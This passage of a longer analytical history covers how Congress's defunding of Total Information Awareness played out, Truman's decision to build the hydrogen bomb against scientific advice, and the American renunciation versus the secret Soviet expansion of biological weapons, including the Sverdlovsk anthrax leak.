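Sniffen (2004), in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, reported for the Associated Press that the intelligence agencies had taken over other projects, though congressional officials would not say which. Two years later Harris traced two of the most important components to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office at NSA headquarters that funds research for the intelligence agencies and was modelled on DARPA. His article, National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), drew on documents and on intelligence sources who would not speak on the record. Together, the two reporters' work gives this picture:

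| Part of Poindexter's office | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Prototype joining the tools together | Moved to ARDA as "Basketball", with funding until at least September 2004 |
| Genoa II | Moved to ARDA as "Topsail", with a new $3.7 million contract in October 2005 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Some of its 18 projects moved to intelligence agencies |
| Translation, war-gaming, detection of biological attacks | Stayed at DARPA |
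| Privacy software | Lost its funding |
| Policy Analysis Market | Cancelled by the Pentagon before the ban |

The evidence for the first row is especially good. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, won a $19 million contract in 2002 to build the prototype. After the ban, one of its executives emailed subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the work would now be called Basketball. A colleague reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion". A later Pentagon document described Basketball in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract.

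Some contractors did lose money. Doug Lenat, whose company built the AI system Cyc, told Sniffen that closing Poindexter's office had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in its budget.

The privacy researchers fared worst. Teresa Lunt, of the Palo Alto Research Center, had been developing software that hid names and recorded what analysts did. Sniffen (2004) reported in *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns* that when she offered to adapt it for ARDA, the office told her it did not want to enter an area that Congress did not want to fund. Congress had written an exemption for analysis tools but had not mentioned privacy tools. Latanya Sweeney, of Carnegie Mellon, had written privacy software for the project on biological attacks, which searched health records for early signs of an outbreak. DARPA kept that project but did not pay for a public field test of her software, and the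 other agencies she approached offered nothing.

In January 2004, DARPA dropped another controversial project, LifeLog, without an order from Congress. LifeLog was an attempt to record nearly everything a person says, sees or does, including phone calls, television programmes and plane tickets, according to Wired's *Pentagon Kills LifeLog Project* (2004). DARPA's spokeswoman gave only "a change in priorities" as the reason, according to *LifeLog Dead* (2004), though the agency may well have wanted to avoid another fight after TIA.

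By September similar ideas had returned in a project called ASSIST, which had a clearer battlefield purpose and raised fewer privacy concerns. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, said in *Pentagon's LifeLog Revived* (2004) that DARPA had tried harder this time to connect the work to a military application. Researchers had learned to do the same under the Mansfield Amendment.

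### Did Congress stop it?

The ACLU called the September vote "a resounding victory for individual liberty", and Wyden said "the lights are out". But Aftergood thought the closure looked like "a shell game", and Poindexter said in Chief Security Officer (2004) that TIA had gone away in name only.

Congress can stop DARPA. It closed one of the agency's offices against the administration's wishes, less than two years after DARPA had opened it. But the negotiators exempted some of the research from the ban in the final act. The surviving projects are therefore poor evidence that the intelligence agencies defied Congress, or that a ban without the exemption, which nobody tried, would have failed.

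In the earlier formula for a funder's leverage, r is the fraction of the withdrawn money that others replace. For the prototype, r was probably close to 1 for at least a year, because Harris found that funding for the key projects had stayed intact, often under the same contracts. For the privacy software, r was apparently zero. Outsiders cannot calculate r for TIA as a whole because the intelligence budget is secret.

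Even Wyden seemed unsure whether the work had stopped. At a Senate hearing in February 2006, he asked the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the FBI whether Poindexter's programmes were "going on somewhere else". Both said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session. By then Topsail was running out of money despite its move to a secret budget, and the Air Force laboratory that managed its contracts said the project was being cancelled.

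The National Academies concluded that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view, freed it from the earlier legal restrictions and blocked research that might have protected privacy. Peter Harsha, a lobbyist for computing researchers, had wanted Congress to allow the research but forbid any use of it until the privacy problems were solved. In *Total Information Awareness* (2006), Harsha also reports the opposing argument of Jim Harper, a privacy campaigner, that government programmes are too hard to shut down once they get big.

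Harper had a point, given how many agencies were already testing TIA. Harsha's alternative also depended on DARPA and the eventual users taking privacy seriously. The Inspector General found no privacy violations, but did find that DARPA thought it was somebody else's job to plan for privacy in real use. Still, Congress could have kept the privacy research at very little cost, since the main privacy project had a budget of about $4 million in 2003.

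### Why the cut was possible

Publicity probably mattered most, as a comparison with ARDA suggests. In September 2002, ARDA awarded $64 million in contracts for a programme called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. The research was similar to TIA's, and at least six of the contractors had also worked for Poindexter. But ARDA had a secret budget and a staff of eight technologists, hardly anyone had heard of it, and Congress left its programme alone. DARPA had published TIA's budget and had Poindexter describe his plans on stage, so critics could add up the spending and quote him.

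TIA also threatened Americans at home. Voters could imagine officials looking through their credit card bills and medical records. Congress wrote the exemption so that much the same tools could be used against foreigners.

Members of both parties opposed TIA, while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. The co-sponsors Wyden named in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization* (2003) were all Democrats, but the Senate had adopted his amendment unanimously. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, drafted his own limits, and concerns raised by him, another Republican and a Democrat led to the Inspector General's audit. The House vote of 407 to 15 is weaker evidence of bipartisan opposition, because members were voting on the whole defence budget and few would have rejected it over TIA.

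A DARPA programme to build AI for use against foreign armies would not make voters worry about their own records, and if it were classified, few of them would know it existed.

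## The hydrogen bomb, built against scientific advice

The US government developed the atomic bomb in secret, and the public learned of the hydrogen bomb only a few weeks before the president decided to pursue it. For most of that time, the only people who knew enough to object were inside the two programmes. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers on nuclear weapons recommended against developing a hydrogen bomb. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to proceed, and the first device exploded in November 1952.

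### The atomic bomb in 1945

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb debate, reports that scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and that hardly any of them questioned the project before Germany's defeat. By then the atomic bomb was nearly finished, so those who objected argued about how to use it.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chances of international control. Their paper, known as the Franck Report, proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took it to Washington but did not get to see the Secretary of War. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, left it at the secretary's office with a note objecting that it ignored the lives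 the bomb might save. A panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, then reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

In July, Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. About 70 Chicago scientists signed it. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August. There is no sign that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

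Both documents came after an official committee had recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb without warning. The scientists also relied on managers who disagreed with them to pass on their arguments. Four years later, the hydrogen bomb's opponents were in a much better position because the government had asked for their advice before the weapon existed.

### From the Soviet test to the advisory report

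An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists called the proposed weapon "the Super". Deuterium is cheap, and a designer could keep adding more, so the explosion had no obvious upper limit. But igniting it would take an atomic bomb and probably a good deal of tritium, another form of hydrogen, which had to be made in reactors. Edward Teller, the physicist keenest on the idea, later counted only three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, none for longer than eight months.

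The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the debris in September. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made nuclear weapons, proposed putting as much effort into the hydrogen bomb as had gone into the atomic bomb. Within a week two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. They had little evidence, but argued that the Soviet Union had a strong incentive to try and that one of its physicists, Pyotr Kapitza, was an expert on light elements. Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 after quarrelling with its head.

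The commission consulted its nine-member General Advisory Committee, which met over the last weekend of October. Oppenheimer had written a week earlier that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was firmly against it, and several participants later credited him with persuading the committee. On the Saturday, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, still expected the work to go ahead, and Fermi thought it should. By Sunday all eight members present opposed a crash programme. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

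The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against developing the hydrogen bomb even though it gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It warned that only a full test could settle whether a design worked. The committee was proposing to give up this one weapon while the country expanded its stock of others. The same report recommended studying how to make more bomb material, adapting atomic bombs for the battlefield and continuing work on "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient.

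They disagreed about how to give up the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", since using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. They doubted that the Soviets would have one within a decade. They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets did, the existing stock of atomic bombs would allow comparable retaliation. The six hoped that the United States could limit war "by example".

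Fermi and Rabi used even stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors.

In terms of the earlier formula for when a state should halt, the two groups differed over L, the value of halting while the rival builds. If atomic bombs would deter the Soviets either way, L is about equal to R, the value of a race. The United States then needs almost no confidence that the Soviets will halt, and should halt whatever they do. Fermi and Rabi also thought atomic bombs were an adequate response, but by tying the pledge to Soviet behaviour they implied that a Soviet Super would matter. Galison and Bernstein fault both groups for never explaining why it would or wouldn't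 matter.

In December, Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and a member of the majority, estimated how much fissionable material the Super would save. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys only 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area. He thought 30 atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target. Each Super would use as much fissionable material as four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced material for four more. A Super would therefore do the work of 30 atomic bombs with the material for eight, a saving of nearly four to one, which DuBridge cut to two or three to one after allowing for other costs.

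### The case for building it

The commissioners split three to two against the Super. Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, set out their views for Truman on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. All five agreed that the Soviets could probably build the weapon in about the time the United States would need. The two in favour, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls first and go ahead only if that failed. Henry Smyth, a physicist who opposed the bomb, argued that a decision against it would be easier to reverse than one to proceed at full speed.

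Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, made nearly the opposite argument about reversal, warning that if the United States renounced the bomb and later changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviets might take the change as a sign of hostile intent. He also doubted that they would believe the renunciation, and thought "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. Most awkwardly for the committee, he pointed out that in June 1945 some of its present members had recommended research on fusion weapons, knowing that such weapons might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

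The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. They thought the bomb might deter war, would give commanders more options and would probably make more efficient use of ore and factories for damaging large areas. They judged that these benefits "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. Teller warned that the American position would be hopeless if the Soviets demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first. McMahon told Truman that he could see no moral difference between one bomb that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same.

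McMahon's argument was a good reply to anyone who accepted the atomic bombing of cities, as the committee's advice on retaliation seemed to. DuBridge answered that the country had no reason to make its moral position worse, even if it was already bad. The military argument was weaker. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the advisers that the weapon's chief value was "psychological". Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon official who dealt with the commission, admitted in mid-November that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it. LeBaron also asked why scientists who had accepted slow work on the Super for years objected as soon as somebody wanted to speed it up, and the committee never gave a clear answer.

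Scientific advice was therefore divided. The official advisers opposed the bomb, but Teller, Lawrence, Alvarez, the mathematician John von Neumann and the chemist Harold Urey supported it. The supporters lobbied harder, and Rabi later regretted that he and his colleagues had gone home after the October meeting.

### Truman's decision

A senator let slip on television that the hydrogen bomb was under discussion, and the Washington Post put the story on its front page on 18 November. Truman responded by forbidding officials and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. He also appointed three men to advise him. David Lilienthal opposed the bomb and Louis Johnson, the Defense Secretary, wanted it, so Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had the deciding voice. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer but could not see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

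In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs sent a longer paper that Truman thought "made a lot of sense". Two of the three commissioners who had voted against the bomb began to waver. On 31 January the three advisers recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that the commission would "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

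In a poll taken around that day, 73% of Americans supported building the bomb and 18% did not. However, the public was almost evenly divided on whether to try for an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68% wanted to try, though most respondents expected the attempt to fail. Officials and advisers could not speak publicly before Truman chose, so it is impossible to know whether an open debate would have changed anything.

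Formally, Truman had approved only enough work to find out whether the bomb was possible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review he ordered the same day, quotes the advisers' question of whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". Acheson had wanted to state explicitly that a decision on production would come later, but Johnson had the sentence removed. The day after the decision, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March, less than six weeks after approving only feasibility work, Truman secretly ordered preparations for mass production, although no one yet knew how to make a single bomb.

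### What the Teller-Ulam design changed

Technical problems then came closer to stopping the programme than the advisers had. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that Teller's design would be extremely hard to ignite, and further work with Fermi suggested that the burning deuterium would go out. In August 1950 it was still "impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950). The estimated need for tritium kept rising, and in November Dean, by then the commission's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary ones. Nearly all work on the Super itself soon stopped while the theorists prepared a test for the following May.

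The laboratory was also short of people. Hans Bethe, one of the country's leading theorists, refused to join, telling its director that developing the weapon was morally wrong. Richard Feynman also declined. Refusals like these probably slowed the calculations, though better calculations of the old design mostly gave more reason to doubt that it would work. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe agreed to consult, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible.

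In March 1951 Teller and Ulam found a way round the problem. Earlier designs used the atomic bomb mainly to heat the fuel. In theirs, X-rays from the atomic bomb would compress the fuel before the blast blew the device apart. In compressed fuel the nuclei collide more often, so the reaction can spread before the energy escapes. A fairly small atomic bomb could then set off a fusion explosion of almost any size, without huge amounts of tritium.

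Oppenheimer supported the new approach at a meeting in Princeton in June 1951. Three years later, at the hearing over his security clearance, he called the design "technically sweet" and said that when you see something like that, "you go ahead and do it" and argue about its use only afterwards. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb. This is hard to reconcile with the 1949 report, in which he rejected the weapon on moral grounds even though he thought it could probably be built. He was defending himself at the hearing, but his support for the design in 1951 is consistent with what he said. Bethe also joined the effort, though he had always said he would if the Soviets might get the bomb first.

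### The attempt to stop the first test

Oppenheimer had not entirely given up. In spring 1952 Acheson set up a panel on disarmament. Its members were Oppenheimer; Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war; Allen Dulles of the CIA; and two others from a foundation and a college (Department of State, *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament*, 1952). To Acheson's surprise, they proposed postponing the first full test, planned for that autumn, and seeking an agreement with the Soviets to ban all tests of hydrogen bombs.

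The proposed test ban would have needed far less trust than a ban on research. Neither country could develop a reliable hydrogen bomb without testing it, and each could expect to detect an explosion that large from outside the other's territory. Secret theoretical work would not have broken the agreement. The agreement had to come before the first test, because afterwards the United States would be asking the Soviets to give up a weapon that the United States had already shown it could build.

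No one in power supported the idea. Acheson and the military wanted the weapon, and Smyth, once an opponent, was thinking about how to exploit the test for psychological effect. The timing was also bad because there was a presidential election in November. According to a State Department comment in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), disarmament "must not become a political football", and the department did not want to seem to be suppressing the panel's work. Truman did try to delay the test until just after the election to keep it out of the campaign, but the commission's advisers told him that even a short delay would be too wasteful, and the device exploded three days before the vote.

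By then Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge had left the General Advisory Committee. Their terms had ended that summer, and Truman did not reappoint them after Urey and several others wrote to him opposing Oppenheimer. In 1954 the commission declared Oppenheimer a security risk, after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was a central issue. Later advisers could see that objecting to a weapon might end their careers in government.

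### Would waiting have cost much?

Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought the United States could safely have taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he compared the actual sequence of tests with two imagined ones. The table below lists the main tests. Its last column applies DuBridge's two-thirds rule to the yields, taking the Hiroshima bomb's yield as 15 kilotons.

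| Date | Test | Yield | Type | Area destroyed, Hiroshima = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10.4 megatons | First Teller-Ulam device, too heavy to use as a weapon | 78 |
| 16 November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | Largest American all-fission bomb | 10 |
| 12 August 1953 | Joe 4 (Soviet) | 400 kilotons | Some fusion, but a design that could not be made arbitrarily large | 9 |
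| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Teller-Ulam design, adaptable for aircraft | 100 |
| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet) | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet bomb comparable to the Teller-Ulam design | 22 |

In both imagined histories the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its atomic bombs, while the Soviets carry on. Joe 4 still explodes in August 1953, but King has already matched it. The Americans then start a crash programme. Mike came 33 months after Truman's decision, and a similar delay after August 1953 would put the equivalent American test in the spring of 1956. York thought better computers and a broader base of research might bring it forward to September 1955.

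In what York called the "worst plausible" history, the Soviets test their own superbomb in November 1955, as they really did. The United States is then between two months ahead and five months behind. York argued that this difference hardly mattered, since building a large stock of weapons takes years after a first test, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. In the history he considered most probable, the Soviets don't test one until 1957 or 1958, because there is no American test in 1952 to show them that a much better design exists or to give them fallout to analyse.

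York had no access to Soviet records. Records opened since then, and the memoirs of Soviet physicists, show that a group including Andrei Sakharov began work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, well before Truman's decision. In February 1950, less than a month after Truman announced that decision, the Soviet government ordered the development of Sakharov's early design, later tested as Joe 4. The announcement may have hastened the order, but the work was already under way. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also concluded that American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme.

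This evidence badly damages Oppenheimer's claim, made to Alvarez over lunch during the October meeting, that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the United States did not. It does much less damage to York's argument, which assumes that the Soviets would ignore American restraint and depends mainly on whether the Mike test helped them. Soviet physicists have said that they learned nothing useful from its fallout, and Sakharov recalled that a chemist absent-mindedly poured one promising sample down the drain. The Soviets worked out their version of the Teller-Ulam idea in spring 1954. Knowing that the Americans had produced an enormous explosion may still have spurred them on, but York's "worst plausible" history now looks more likely than he thought.

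Even then, the military disadvantage of waiting looks small. By the figures in the table, RDS-37 would have destroyed a little over twice the area that King could. The United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons in 1955, and the Soviet Union had roughly 200. York's case is weaker on the American timetable. Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for a 1951 fusion experiment, which the government had added in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without that experiment, the idea might have taken longer than York allowed. The political damage from waiting is also hard to judge. Washington had reacted with alarm in 1949 when the Soviets tested a weapon the United States had had for four years, and a Soviet superbomb with no American equivalent would presumably have caused more.

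York's best hope was that a delay would leave the decision to Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put their chance of preventing the superbomb at much less than even. Eisenhower faced a related choice in 1954, after fallout from Bravo sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. He worried aloud about a future of "more and more bombs" and seriously considered a moratorium on tests. The Joint Chiefs and Strauss, whom he had made chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it, and in June he reluctantly took their advice.

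## Biological weapons, renounced by one side and built in secret by the other

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had again argued for keeping a weapon, but this time the president did not take their advice. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The Soviet government later signed a treaty banning these weapons while secretly expanding its own programme, which became the largest in history.

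### The American programme and the 1969 review

The US Army began work on germ weapons in 1943 at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland, when officials feared that Germany or Japan might use them first. By the 1960s the Army also had a factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and a testing ground in Utah. It had anthrax and tularaemia to kill people, Q fever and a form of encephalitis to make soldiers too ill to fight, and fungi to destroy wheat and rice. Researchers in both superpowers selected the hardiest and most virulent strains and tried to make some resistant to antibiotics, as the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

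*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American programme, notes that secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. But commanders had little use for them, because infected soldiers can fight on for days before they fall ill, and a change in the wind can carry the germs back to the attacker.

Public pressure helped to start the review. Some 6,000 sheep had died near the Utah testing ground in 1968. A nerve agent was to blame, but most people did not distinguish between chemical and biological weapons. The government was also being criticised for spraying herbicides in Vietnam. Melvin Laird, the Defense Secretary, requested a study of both kinds of weapon. The review took more than six months and, according to Nixon's *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the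 Presidents, 1969), was the first in over 15 years.

Nixon's public reason for renouncing biological weapons was their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. In private he relied on the nuclear deterrent. William Safire, then his speechwriter and later the columnist who attacked Total Information Awareness, recalled Nixon saying that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

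Scientists who advised the government had another argument. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned that American research would teach poorer countries to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had the most to lose from this because it already had nuclear weapons, which were expensive and which few countries could copy. The review in Issues in Science and Technology suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade other countries that germ weapons had little military value, though he had reason to know this was misleading.

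The Pentagon had long insisted that it needed the weapons to match the Soviets, as Time's *Defense* reported that week. In 1950 the Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs had pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1969, by contrast, Defense Secretary Laird wanted to end the biological programme, so Nixon could overrule the Chiefs with Laird's support. The programme was also small and had few supporters outside the part of the Army that ran it.

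The United States had paid for, tested and stockpiled biological weapons, which more than meets the earlier test of whether a government wants a weapon. Its decision to give them up still doesn't refute Greenwood's claim, which was about what agreements can stop, because Nixon made that decision before there was any agreement to sign.

### What the Army destroyed and what it kept

In February 1970, Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Pine Bluff factory became a toxicology laboratory, and cancer researchers moved into part of Fort Detrick. An Army institute there continued to develop vaccines and treatments.

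In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite the president's order. The lapse was small compared with the Soviet programme, but it happened under a government that sincerely meant to give up these weapons.

Nixon also kept chemical weapons for retaliation and excluded herbicides and tear gas from his promises. His decision resembled the General Advisory Committee's recommendation on the hydrogen bomb, since he gave up one weapon but kept others that could serve many of the same purposes.

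Nixon's public statement limited biological research to "defensive measures such as immunization and safety measures". The secret order that Kissinger sent out the same day, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where this was necessary to work out what defences the country needed. There is a sensible reason for this exception, since nobody can test a vaccine against an airborne attack without making some germs airborne. But an official could use it to justify almost any experiment as a study of what an enemy might do.

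### The convention's test of purpose

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969, separating them from chemical weapons for the first time. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the two governments removed the British draft's provisions for on-site verification and its ban on research. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it had none to lose by signing a treaty without inspections.

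The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and the convention contains no list of forbidden germs. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

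Under this test, a laboratory may grow a flask of anthrax to try out a vaccine, but a government with tonnes of dried spores would struggle to name a peaceful use for them. Judging by purpose also extends the ban to germs nobody had thought of in 1972, including genetically engineered ones, whereas a list would soon have been out of date. But an inspector can count flasks and still has to infer what they are for, and much of the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon.

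A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could block any investigation of itself.

American defensive work later came close to violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless bacteria. The Pentagon also planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials maintained that the projects were defensive, though some in the government had doubted whether the bomblet was legal. If American spies had found the same three projects in Russia, the US government would probably have called them a violation. Political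 scientists use the term "security dilemma" for cases where one state's precautions look threatening to another, which then arms itself in response.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s. At the end of 1971, while the US Army was destroying the American stocks, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion, according to CISSM. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, described the expansion as essentially the opposite of Nixon's decision. Genetic engineering was just becoming possible, and Soviet leaders wanted to use it to make weapons that ordinary breeding could not produce.

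Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973, the year after the Soviet Union signed the convention. It presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and it did make them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes about forty research and production sites, with staff split roughly evenly between new weapons and cures, so a visitor could have toured half the organisation without seeing anything illegal.

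The whole programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, put the programme's workforce at about 60,000. The Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made the decisions, and Zilinskas reports that even Biopreparat's managers did not know how their superiors had reached them.

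Many of the Soviet scientists apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. Since 1949, Soviet propaganda had falsely accused the United States of using germ weapons. In the late 1960s the United States made the suspicion more plausible by running a secret deception campaign to suggest that it had a hidden biological weapons programme. The historians quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* call this "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced the Soviets' belief. The campaign cannot explain the Soviet programme, which was already forty years old, but a government that means to set an example should not also spread rumours that it is secretly doing the opposite.

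### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 km east of Moscow. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not reveal the cause even to the local health authorities, who might have saved more people had they known. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that the anthrax came from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city that belonged to the Ministry of Defence rather than to Biopreparat.

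The meat story had some credibility because anthrax had been common among livestock in the region since before 1917. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal. Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon's government, was among the American scientists who found their account plausible but wanted more evidence. He finally got permission to work in the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

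Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) had to reconstruct the hospital records for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* because the KGB had confiscated them. They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes and hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and survivors about where each patient had been. This gave them 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

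The investigators knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked, and plotted where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. All but six fell inside a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Tainted meat would be unlikely to cause cases in a straight line. Sheep and cattle had also died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

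Five army reservists helped to date the release, because they lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes at a base inside it, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that, between those dates, the wind had blown along the strip only on the Monday. It blew that way in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. The spores must therefore have escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April.

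The team also estimated how many spores had escaped. At a ceramics works 2.8 km downwind, about 2% of the people in one building had died. If a dose of 8,000 inhaled spores would kill half the people exposed to it, and people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys do, then a dose of nine spores would kill 2%. Using that dose and a model of how the plume spread, the team calculated a release of about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions about susceptibility gave a figure 150 times larger, but still less than a gram.

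A gram of anthrax is well within what a vaccine laboratory might hold, and officers at Compound 19 said they had been developing a vaccine. So although the study refuted the official story, it did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Meselson and colleagues said they still did not know what work had gone on there or what had caused the leak. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that one shift at an anthrax-drying plant removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machines without it. He heard this from colleagues and was not there.

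### The defectors and Yeltsin

Western governments learned the programme's full scale from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States and Britain confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in 1991 the two sides exchanged visits. Alibek was on the Soviet team that toured Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and the Utah testing ground that December. He had expected to find an American weapons programme, but he found old buildings that nobody had used for weapons work in years. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992.

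Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He had acknowledged the wider programme earlier that year, and in April he had ordered an end to offensive research. *Soviet biological weapons program*, an encyclopedia article, quotes a 2012 history that concluded his decree was not obeyed.

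Russia agreed that September to let British and American visitors into its facilities, but the visits stopped within a few years without reaching the main military laboratories, which are still closed to outsiders. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" in their history of the programme, and since 2021 the US government has stated flatly that Russia has an offensive programme. Yeltsin's admission shows that a leader can order a secret programme to stop without being able to ensure that it does.

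### Was the United States harmed by stopping?

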